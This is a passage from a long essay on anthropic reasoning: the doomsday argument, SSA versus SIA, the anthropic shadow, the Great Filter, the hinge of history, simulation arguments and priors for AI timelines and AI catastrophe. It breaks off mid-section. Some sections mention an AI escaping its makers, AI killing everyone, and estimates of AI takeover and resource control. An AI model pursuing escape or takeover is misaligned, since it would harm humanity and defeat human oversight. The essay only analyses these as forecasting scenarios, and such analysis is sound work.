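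Brewer and his colleagues accept this. They also accept the reversed arguments that Neal finds absurd, in which a person who knows she is the last human alive has evidence that few people lived before her. They reply that she would also have much better evidence about past populations, which would outweigh the evidence from being last. That is true, and it explains why the result seems absurd. But we have no comparable evidence about future populations to outweigh the doomsday argument.

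They also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusions if the class is large enough to cover the question. This is true only if the share of all observers who are human does not depend on how many humans there will be. Suppose we knew that the universe contained a billion billion non-human observers. The class of humans and the class of all observers are both large enough, because both include every human. The smaller human total gains a factor of 1,000 if the class is humans, but only 1.0002 if it is all observers, because the chance of being selected is then about one in a billion billion under either total.

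### From belief to decision

Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these problems and asks instead what people should do. Suppose everyone who wakes in the coin case can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They all reason alike, so at any given price either all of them will buy or none will. If they pay £x, each gains £(1 − x) on tails and loses £x on heads.

If you care about everyone's total winnings, tails counts ten times, since ten people win. The expected total is

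½ × 10(1 − x) − ½ × x = 5 − 5.5x

so you should buy at any price below about 91p. If you care about average winnings, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and you should pay no more than 50p. These prices match the credences in tails that SIA and SSA give on waking. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the machine and the coin, and bet differently because they value other people's winnings differently. (For selfish people, Armstrong finds that the price depends on how one defines selfishness.)

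He treats the presumptuous philosopher the same way. If the philosopher cares about the total winnings of all philosophers like him, it makes sense for him to accept enormous odds on the larger universe, because so many of them would win there. If he cares only about himself, he bets at even odds.

Armstrong recasts the doomsday argument as a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability occurs. Someone who wants to raise the average person's wealth will choose the second, because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people. Armstrong attributes this choice, which looks like fear of extinction, to a quirk of caring about averages. He concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities imply.

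A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction could follow this advice and use the 5 percent. The advice is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether humanity will survive, since Armstrong answers a different question. His approach does explain why betting arguments have failed to settle the dispute between SSA and SIA: each side counts the winnings differently.

### The anthropic shadow

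Selection effects might also distort what we learn from the past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors tend to underestimate the rate of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing. They called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose giant impacts hit 50 out of every 100 planets, and nine out of ten impacts leave no observers. Then 50 planets have observers and no impact, 5 have observers and an impact, and 45 have no observers. Only 5 of the 55 planets with observers, or 9 percent, have an impact in their past. Observers who treated their own histories as a fair sample would estimate the impact rate at 9 percent, when it is actually 50 percent.

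Thomas, who gave the argument from expected ratios, disputed in 2024 that this creates a bias. We can compare this dangerous universe with a safe one, where impacts hit only 2 planets in 100, and suppose that your planet's record shows no impact. Among inhabited planets, 91 percent have a clean record in the dangerous universe and 99.8 percent in the safe one. If you take your own existence as given, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 in favour of safety, so a clean record is only weak evidence that your universe is safe.

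But the safe universe also has more inhabited planets, about 98 in every 100 instead of 55. Under SIA, our existence counts as evidence, so this difference multiplies the ratio by about 1.8, bringing it to 1.96. An immortal spectator who picked one planet in advance and watched it escape would get the same ratio, 98 to 50, so the anthropic shadow disappears for someone who uses SIA.

The same disagreement arises over the origin of life. Carter argued that life on Earth does not show that life starts easily, because we would have to find ourselves on a living planet either way. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, replies that we should ask how probable the evidence was before it came about. His example is whether your parents used contraception. If their chance of conceiving in a year was 85 percent without it and 1 percent with it, and you initially thought it equally likely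 that they did or did not use it, your existence should make you 99 percent confident that they did not, even though you could not have observed your own absence. The example is persuasive, but it has the same limit as the example of the sailor's child, because your parents existed either way.

The shadow also hides only events that leave almost no observers. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would have left billions of people to record it, so its absence from the record is reasonably good evidence about how likely such a war was. Impacts on the Moon did not kill anyone on Earth, so our survival hardly biases the count of lunar craters.

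### The Great Filter and AI

The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the original doomsday argument but leads to another one. The economist Robin Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. We see no such civilisations, so at least one step in that development must be very hard. *The Great Filter* distinguishes an early filter, which humanity has already passed, from a late one, which is still ahead.

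Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA favours a late filter. Suppose that only one planet in a billion produces a civilisation that spreads. With an early filter, one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and its civilisation goes on to spread. With a late filter, one planet in a thousand reaches our stage, but only one in a million of those civilisations spreads. Among a billion planets, one civilisation reaches our stage if the filter is early and a million do if it is late, so SIA favours the late filter by a million to one. This shift arises because the two cases differ in the number of civilisations at our stage. The original doomsday argument compares futures for a single human history, with one person at each birth rank, so the number of observers at our stage is the same in each future and SIA produces no such shift.

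Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that Grace had shown that self-indication implies doom, given a Great Filter. Her thesis (abstract quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric*, 2015) applied three rules to the filter and found that all of them imply a greater risk of extinction than people otherwise think, though SSA does so only for some choices of parameters. Whether SSA does so can depend on the reference class. If a civilisation that spreads has a billion times the population of one at our stage, SSA favours a late filter by nearly a million to one when the class contains everybody, but favours neither an early nor a late filter when the class contains only people at our stage.

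*SIA won't doom you* objects that the model leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and our failure to see anybody else means more if others have had billions of years to appear.

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace also argues that SIA makes an intelligence explosion less likely. An AI that escaped its makers and expanded through space would be as visible as any other civilisation, so it could not be the filter. If the filter is late, something nearly always stops civilisations before they build such an AI, or stops the AI itself. The argument is less reassuring than its title, because an AI that killed everyone but did not expand through space would be consistent with a late filter.

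In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates that self-spreading machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Under SSA, we can learn little about how common such machines are from living in an unfilled region, since all observers live in such regions. Under SIA, he finds that the favoured universe is about 63 percent full. But he assumes that launches become more common as observers do. If civilisations could be common and almost never launch such machines, SIA would favour that universe instead, as Grace concludes. Kipping notes that there is no definitive theory of anthropic reasoning.

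### The chance of being simulated

Within a single world, both rules give the same result as Bostrom's indifference principle, which sets your credence in being simulated equal to the fraction of people like you who are simulated. But they assign different probabilities to a world with many simulations. In Thomas's example, there is a 10 percent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and otherwise there are no simulations. SSA gives a credence of about 10 percent in being simulated. SIA gives 91 percent, because the world with simulations has 101 times as many people like you and so gets 101 times the weight. Thomas and his critics were divided between these same two answers.

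Simulations also undo Grace's argument for a late filter. In the example above, a billion planets produce one spreading civilisation whether the filter is early or late. Suppose that civilisation runs a trillion simulations of civilisations at our stage. The million extra unsimulated civilisations in the late-filter world then make almost no difference to the total, so SIA no longer favours either filter. Instead, it makes us nearly certain that we are simulated. If we assume that we are not simulated, the million-to-one preference for a late filter returns.

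### How far a forecast may move

The choice between these rules can matter more than all the ordinary evidence. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach 113 billion total births in a century and 200 billion in a little under 800 years. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 1 percent chance to extinction within a century, 4 percent to extinction at around 200 billion births, and 95 percent to a future with 200 trillion births. Under SSA with all humans as the reference class, the chance of extinction within a century rises to 30 percent. Under SIA, it stays at 1 percent if she leaves out the Great Filter and simulations.

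She might average the forecasts, weighting each by her credence in the reasoning behind it. If she gives that version of SSA 10 percent credence and otherwise keeps her original estimate, the average is 3.9 percent. But she would need a reason for the 10 percent, and an argument she thinks is probably wrong would still have almost quadrupled her forecast. She would also have to give some weight to SIA's conclusions about the filter and simulations, which are even more extreme.

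Bostrom, who has worked on these rules since the 1990s, doubts the doomsday argument and thinks no one yet understands the subject well enough to be very confident in any of the rules. A forecaster should therefore base her published estimate on the ordinary evidence alone, which in this case gives 1 percent. If she finds one of the rules convincing, she can report the adjusted figure separately, along with the rule and the reference class. Readers who reject the rule can then ignore the adjustment, and those who accept it can check whether she also accepts Adam's deer or the philosopher's trillion-to-one odds.

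## Whether living at a turning point should make us doubt it

The doomsday argument starts from a person's place in the order of births. Many AI forecasts imply that people alive now are in another unusual position, because what we do in the next few decades could shape everything afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". Some people think any given generation is so unlikely to be in this position that it counts against the forecasts. Others take our apparent position as a sign that we are simulated.

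### MacAskill's argument

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes two views that would put us at or near the hinge. On the "time of perils" view, humanity has become able to destroy itself before becoming wise enough not to, so the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will later fall. On the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, will be able to impose its values on the rest of history.

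MacAskill wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good. He therefore defines a person's influence as how much good they could expect to do by spending a fixed amount directly rather than investing it. He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of the astronomical number who will ever live.

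Under SSA, your prior for being in the top million of n people is a million divided by n. If 100 trillion people are still to come, that is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people, and the prior falls to 1 in a million trillion.

Raising a prior of 1 in 100 million to 10 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 11 million, because the odds have to go from about 1:100,000,000 to 1:9. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial just reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as "decisive" evidence. Even a ratio of 100 would raise the prior only to 1 in a million. The arguments for lock-in and for a time of perils are informal, and he sees no reason to give them more weight than a well-run trial.

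People sometimes rightly believe things that had tiny priors. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet when you see one, you can be confident that you saw it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when, as with the ordered pack, a fairly plausible alternative would explain why it seems true. For the hinge claim, the alternative is that we are reasoning badly. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times, and those who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to believe the risk is high. He cites the Qin philosopher Li Si, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If one in 100 people who are not at the hinge would have arguments as convincing as ours,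 then having such arguments multiplies the odds that we are at the hinge by at most 100.

MacAskill's own discussion shows that an informal argument can be worth much more than that. The world economy has recently grown by about 3.5 percent a year. Even at 2 percent, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth must be a brief phase. He says that if you see a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in such a phase, you should see at least a 10 percent chance that it falls in the 10,000-year period we live in. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives this century 0.1 percent. If humanity lasts another billion years, an even prior would have given this century 1 in 10 million, so this short argument about growth has the effect of a likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

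He calls this the strongest argument for the hinge claim, but replies that it does not favour this century over the next few. He also argues that influence has been rising as people learn more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the far future. If knowledge keeps growing, our successors will be better placed than we are to improve it.

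### Replies from Mogensen and Ord

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live, so if we knew that version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. The prior for being among the million most influential of them is then the expected value of 1/N, which can be very different from 1 divided by the expected value of N. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation, and otherwise a trillion trillion people will live. The expected value of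 N is about 10^18, but the expected value of 1/N is at least

0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000

which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's 1 in a million trillion.

Nearly all of that 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that we are the last generation, in which case being in the top million is not very remarkable. MacAskill could reply that altruists who care about the long future should consider only worlds that have one. But anyone deciding whether to work on preventing extinction has to consider short futures too, because preventing extinction is what would make them long.

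Mogensen also doubts the argument from rising influence, partly because it depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count work that lastingly changes a society's values as direct spending. Also, if the value of investing has risen as fast as the value of spending, the upward trend gives us no reason to wait.

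The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the even prior is the main mistake. Extinction or permanent lock-in in an early century would prevent the same event from happening later, so the prior should be higher for early centuries than for late ones. He illustrates this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each period, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start, then after n periods without the event, its probability in the next period is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a probability of 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers to measure time in human lives. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century counts as roughly a twentieth of history and the probability is about 5 percent. He favours a variant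 that gives half that probability.

The table shows how much the choice of claim and prior matters.

| Claim | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| We are in the top million of a trillion trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in a million trillion | about 10^17 |
| We are in the top million of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| We are in the top million of those alive or to come, with a 10% chance that we are the last generation (Mogensen) | at least 1 in 77,000 | at most 8,600 |
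| An event that settles humanity's future happens this century (Ord) | 1 in 20 | 2.1 |

MacAskill answers that Ord's method gives inconsistent results and treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives, such as "funniest". Suppose only three people will ever live. Laplace's rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. These add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. Applied century by century, the rule also gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now, and Ord concedes that this counts against it.

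Ord uses the rule for events that rule out later ones, when nobody knows how long history will last. He would not use it for superlatives in a population of known size. This restriction is reasonable, but it means he and MacAskill are giving priors for different claims. A superintelligence could lock in its values this century even if nobody alive now could affect which values those are. An altruist who spent money on the problem would then have achieved nothing.

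Ord's best point is that MacAskill's prior is tiny because it assumes an enormous future, so it cannot also be evidence that humanity will survive to have one. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction this century does not contradict the prior. Neither does a forecast that machines will reach some capability by 2040, unless the forecaster adds that their arrival will settle the far future. The prior does count against the bolder claim that humanity will last for billions of years and that people alive today have more power over those years than anyone who comes later. AI has advanced a great deal since MacAskill was writing in 2020, but that progress is better evidence about when capable machines will arrive than about whether the values of the first ones will last forever.

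### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky (2021), in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, argues that this century could produce technology for expanding rapidly through the galaxy, and so could determine what happens there for tens of billions of years. He calls this view "wild" and says this was probably the main reason he doubted such arguments for many years. He changed his mind because the alternatives are also strange. If expansion takes another 100,000 years, we still live in roughly the first hundred-thousandth of a ten-billion-year history. Expansion might never happen, but anyone confident of that must be confident that something will always prevent it.

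Karnofsky is right that nobody can avoid an unusual position by choosing later dates. But his argument shows only that our era is unusual, which leaves open whether our century is. A period of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries, so someone who is sure that the hinge lies within it, and has no other information, should give this century a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. Raising that to 10 percent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111. Ordinary evidence about AI could conceivably meet that demanding standard, but it could not meet a standard of 11 million.

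### An unusual life as evidence of simulation

Bad reasoning could explain why we seem to live at a turning point, but so could simulators who prefer dramatic periods, because their preference would make that experience more common. *Our Reality*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a superintelligence might run simulations of worlds like ours to learn what rival superintelligences value before it meets them. Many people who seem to live just before superintelligence arrives would then be simulated, which would explain why we find ourselves there.

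Carlsmith rejects a version of this reasoning that applies to individuals, in which someone unusually powerful or famous has extra evidence of being simulated. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines, and supposes that both are 60 percent confident that something prevents simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated ones. Suppose also that if nothing does, there will be 1,000 simulated copies of the janitor's life and a million of Trump's. By the usual simulation argument, the janitor should be 39.96 percent confident that he is simulated (40% × 1,000/1,001), and Trump should be 39.99996 percent confident. The extra copies hardly matter, because neither man's confidence that he is simulated can exceed the 40 percent chance he gives to simulated people outnumbering unsimulated ones.

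The reply assumes that simulators also copy janitors in large numbers. If they simulated only famous people, the janitor, unlike Trump, could be sure he wasn't simulated. Even then, Trump's credence that he was simulated would stay below 40 percent, unless his fame was also evidence that simulations are common.

Whether seeming pivotal is evidence for simulations depends on the reference class, the group of observers you treat yourself as a random member of. Suppose that one person in a million seems pivotal in a world without simulations, and that one simulated person in 100 does in a world full of them. If the class contains only these people, seeming pivotal favours the world of simulations by nearly 10,000 to 1. Now suppose that the simulating civilisation also has a million ordinary descendants for every simulated person, none of whom seems pivotal. If the class includes them too, only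 about one observer in 100 million seems pivotal in that world, and the evidence favours the world without simulations by about 100 to 1. Carlsmith mentions this difficulty, and suspects that the argument persuades people mostly in a vaguer way, in which an unlikely life suggests that something weird is going on and a simulation is the first weird thing that comes to mind.

### Is our era worth simulating?

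The argument also works only if simulators are interested in periods like ours. People who expect this interest often explain it by the possibility of cooperation between civilisations that can never communicate. A civilisation that knew what a distant one valued could act partly for its benefit, expecting it to do the same in return. To learn what other species value, it might simulate the periods in which their values become fixed. Critics answer that a species' values may depend mostly on its biology, in which case simulators would do better to study its evolution. A superintelligence might also work out what other species value without simulating anybody.

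Grace objects more generally that simulating our history may take very little of an advanced civilisation's resources, but so would astronomically many other things. Because its resources are finite, it can do only a few of them. Running a simulated brain takes about as many resources as running one in touch with the real world, so she expects most minds that think they are in a particular place to be right.

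The difficulty for Grace is that future minds could vastly outnumber past ones. Suppose a trillion humans live before simulations become possible, and their descendants then create a billion billion minds. If one in 10,000 of these minds wrongly believes that it lives before simulations, there are 100 trillion such minds, and 99 percent of all those with that belief are wrong. If only one in 10 million does, there are 100 billion such minds, and 9 percent of all those with the belief are wrong. Nobody has a basis for choosing between these shares, so we cannot infer how often anyone would simulate our era from a plausible motive for doing so.

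In 2026 a critic of the argument raised a different objection, that the people who find their position suspicious are a selected group. Curiosity about large questions leads people both to read about simulations and to work in AI. Suppose that one person in 10,000 works on AI, but half of the people who think about simulation arguments do. Working on AI is then no surprise for someone who thinks about these arguments, and even if every simulated person who thinks about them worked on AI, the likelihood ratio in favor of being simulated would be only 2.

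This explains why many readers of these arguments are close to AI, but only partly explains why they live in this century. Nobody could have encountered the arguments in their present form before computers existed, which rules out most of the past, but our descendants could think about them for millions of years. The critic also doubts that being close to AI gives a person much influence. An engineer who approves a change that raises a service's reliability from 99.2 to 99.3 percent works at the centre of the industry but may have no effect on its direction.

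### The lottery ticket

We can test both readings of an unusual position on a woman who thinks she has won a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner. Suppose that, glancing at the results, she would mistake one losing ticket in 100,000 for the winner. Her chance of having won rises from 1 in ten million to about 1 in 100, so she probably misread the number. If the lottery office then confirms the win, and would wrongly confirm one losing ticket in 100,000, the odds become about 1,000 to 1 in her favour. MacAskill's advice to suspect an error first is therefore sound, and she can follow it and still come to believe that she won.

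No one can confirm the hinge claim the way a lottery office can confirm a winning ticket. People can find more arguments for it, but these often share assumptions, so they are not independent checks, and nobody knows how often such arguments mislead. The lottery's prior is also much firmer, since the organisers know how many tickets they sold and each has the same chance. The prior for the hinge claim depends on the number of future people, which depends partly on what happens at the supposed hinge. Ord's view is closer to a lottery in which the organisers check tickets in numerical order and stop at the first winner, which gives low numbers an advantage.

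Suppose a lottery winner initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that simulators exist who copy only lottery winners, 999 times each. If she compares herself only with other winners, she should now be about 1 percent confident that she is simulated. If she reasons as a random member of everyone who plays, simulated or not, a win is about 1,000 times more likely in the world with simulators, and her confidence that she is simulated rises to 91 percent. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion about a lottery. Those who reject it must either assign such simulators a much lower prior probability or compare the winner with a narrower group. Someone whose life seems pivotal has the same choice.

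Rapid progress in AI, unlike a lottery win, bears on whether anyone could build a simulated world. Such progress makes it somewhat more likely that civilisations like ours will eventually acquire the necessary technology, which weakens one of the alternatives to the simulation hypothesis in Bostrom's argument. The janitor and the president have both seen the same progress, so it gives them equal reason to think they are simulated.

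## Where starting probabilities come from

Anyone who asks whether a pivotal life is evidence of simulation needs a prior probability that simulators exist. Most of the evidence about simulations and AI catastrophe has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so people's conclusions come mainly from their priors. People have tried to justify their priors by dividing credence evenly, counting past failures, looking at similar events and preferring simple hypotheses.

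### Dividing credence evenly

The indifference principle assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one over another, and it sometimes works very well. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor would cross one of a set of parallel lines drawn two needle lengths apart. If every distance from the nearest line and every angle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32 percent. People who have dropped needles and counted the crossings have found frequencies close to that.

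The philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes a case in *Laws and Symmetry* where the principle contradicts itself. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has faces of 1 square centimetre, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, so if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. A person who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of these answers.

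Van Fraassen points out that if we say the question has no answer until we know which quantity the factory varies at random, we abandon the principle, which was supposed to provide a probability when we lack such information.

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, tries to save some uses of the principle by applying it to the quantity that explains the others. Suppose a traveller covers 100 miles in between one and two hours, at a speed of between 50 and 100 miles per hour. The chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely and 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the speed explains the duration. This is sensible, but it requires knowing something about the process. For example, a factory that cuts cubes to a random edge length would make a different proportion of small cubes from one that pours a random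 volume of metal. We know even less about what determines whether a world contains simulations.

### Even odds on a simulated world

The astronomer David Kipping applies the principle of indifference to the simulation question in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). He merges the first two of Bostrom's three alternatives into a "physical hypothesis" that nobody ever simulates conscious beings. He gives this hypothesis a prior of one half, and gives the other half to the hypothesis that somebody does.

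If simulations exist, Kipping supposes that one unsimulated civilization runs a number of them, that some of the simulated civilizations run the same number again, and so on until the computing power runs out. Suppose that each civilization that runs simulations runs ten, that half of the simulated civilizations run some too, and that the process stops after three rounds. The rounds contain 10, 50 and 250 simulations, or 310 in total, so 310 of the 311 realities are simulated. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives

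P(simulated) = ½ × 310/311 + ½ × 0 = 49.8 percent

More simulations would bring our chance of being simulated closer to 50 percent but never above it. Kipping also considers that we have not run any such simulations ourselves. This is true of all civilizations under the physical hypothesis and about 90 percent of them in the example with simulations, so our chance of being simulated falls to 47 percent. If we started running simulations, the physical hypothesis would be false. We would be one of 31 civilizations that run them, 30 of which are simulated, so the chance would jump to 97 percent.

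Kipping is right that people who claim a billion-to-one chance of being simulated have assumed that the simulations exist. But his one half comes from how he divided the possibilities. Other divisions seem just as natural:

| Possibilities given equal credence | Chance that simulations exist | Chance of being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody runs simulations, or nobody does | 1/2 | just under 1/2 |
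| Bostrom's three alternatives | 1/3 | just under 1/3 |
| Yes or no to "Do civilizations become posthuman?", then yes or no to "If so, do they run simulations?" | 1/4 | just under 1/4 |
| No simulations, thousands, millions or billions | 3/4 | just under 3/4 |

Kipping merges Bostrom's first two alternatives because nobody runs simulations in either. But someone who divides the possibilities by outcome could also separate a world with thousands of simulations from one with billions. Kipping says one half is the highest probability anyone can assign to our being simulated, but the last row of the table shows that it can be higher.

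His calculation also treats our existence as equally probable under both hypotheses, as SSA does. Under SIA, the world with 311 realities would get 311 times the weight of the world with one, and the chance of being simulated would be 99.4 percent. Bostrom's indifference principle does not help choose between SSA and SIA, because it applies only when you already know what fraction of observers are simulated.

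AI forecasters who rely on indifference face the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster knows only that human-level AI will arrive within a century, and that it needs at least as much computing power as today's largest systems and at most ten billion times as much. If she spreads her credence evenly over the years, she gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. She could instead spread her credence over the computing power needed, and estimate that the power available will grow a hundredfold in those ten years. Spreading it evenly over the powers of ten gives a 20 percent chance, because two of the ten are within reach. Spreading it evenly over the amounts themselves gives a chance of about one in 100 million.

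### Counting the years without success

Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used to estimate the chance of a decisive event this century, treats every possible value of an unknown chance as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after n failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to build human-level AI, there have been 70 failures, and the rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4 percent, of success in the next year. The chance of success within the next ten years, under the same rule, is 10/81, or about 12 percent.

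*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shows that this rule can give implausibly high probabilities, which also depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last. In 1956, the rule would have given researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. If each attempt lasted a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance would have been 99 percent.

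The length of an attempt hardly matters after 70 years. A record of 840 failed months also gives about 1.4 percent for the next twelve months. The initial 50 percent matters much more, and Davidson replaces it with a first-trial probability, p, which is the chance of success on the first attempt. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success after n failures is

1/(1/p + n)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. With Davidson's preferred value of 1/300, the probability of success after 70 failures is 1/370, or 0.27 percent, for the next year and 2.6 percent for the next ten. The failures reduce Laplace's estimate by a factor of 36, from 1/2 to 1/72, but they reduce Davidson's by less than a fifth, because 70 years without success is unsurprising if success was unlikely in any given year.

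The result therefore depends mostly on the 1/300, which Davidson bases on four comparison classes. The one he considers most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. A value of 1/300 implies a 25 percent chance of success within the first century. Using notable mathematical conjectures instead would give about 1/170, the yearly chance that an open one was solved. Davidson thinks all of these arguments are fairly weak and considers anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. For 2021 to 2036, that range gave chances of 1.5 to 8.9 percent.

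### What counts as an attempt

Davidson's model assumes that every attempt, or "trial", has the same unknown chance of success. If a trial is a calendar year, 1960 counts as much as 2020, even though far more people were working on AI in 2020. He therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in all the research ever done on AI. He sets the chance per trial so that the forecast would stay the same for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. That adds failures to the record, but it also adds future attempts, and the chance of success by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent.

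Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Using this definition raises his estimate to 15 percent, partly because he gives some weight to starting the count only when computers became powerful enough to compare with a brain.

The starting date can matter even more. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so one could start the count in 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is then 0.22 percent. But this calculation gives a year in ancient Egypt the same weight as a recent year. When Davidson gives less weight to years with slower technological progress, the estimate rises to about 3 percent.

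He averages over the definitions and reaches 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. His model deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems already are, so that forecasters can add this evidence afterwards. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) originally relied on such evidence, using measurements of the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete. These measurements are more informative about the next few years than a count of years without success.

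### Looking for similar events

Davidson's count concerns when human-level AI will arrive. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses comparison classes to estimate what it will do. He looks for groups of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and records how often they ended in catastrophe. These are some of his results for a fifty-year period:

| Comparison class | What he measures | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
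|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Existing AI systems | Estimated chance that one kills everyone | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Estimated chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
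| Newly dominant species, such as humans | Share of other species driven to extinction | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

His prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1/10,000 to 1/6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. He describes the work as rough and expects people to adjust the numbers. He also estimates that AI might control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's resources.

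Some of these numbers depend more on assumptions than they appear to. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff has to combine a record of zero with a prior, which adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. If there have been ten threatening inventions, this gives 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent, for the next one. Laplace's rule would give 8.3 percent. The estimate also depends on how inventions are counted, such as whether atomic and hydrogen bombs are one invention or two. With 100 inventions, the first prior gives only 0.5 percent.

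The choice of average also changes the starting probability. For newly dominant species, the weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7 percent, but the weighted geometric mean, which is less affected by the largest numbers, is 0.5 percent.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem, where the classes contain events rather than observers, as they do in SSA. Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies do not determine which class to use. For example, a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons is both a smoker and a marathon runner, and the two groups have different death rates. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this is a problem for every major account of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have used it to criticise estimates of extinction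 risk from AI.

An insurer can work around the reference class problem by comparing its predictions with the claims it receives and trying other classes if they don't match. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. By that argument, they cannot solve it for human extinction from AI, which is an individual case.

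Freitas-Groff addresses the complaint that such forecasting turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison class with one of its own. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, people who expect extinction can point to what humans did to other large animals. This is a good reason to list the classes, but it does not justify treating their average as a measured risk.

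It is hard to find a comparison class for the simulation hypothesis. One could use past claims that the world is very different from how it appears, such as Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves, which was right, and Descartes' deceiving demon, which nobody has been able to check.

### Preferring simple hypotheses

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Description-length priors turn this preference into a number. Each hypothesis is written as a computer program that would reproduce the data, and if the shortest such program is L bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior weight of

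2^-L

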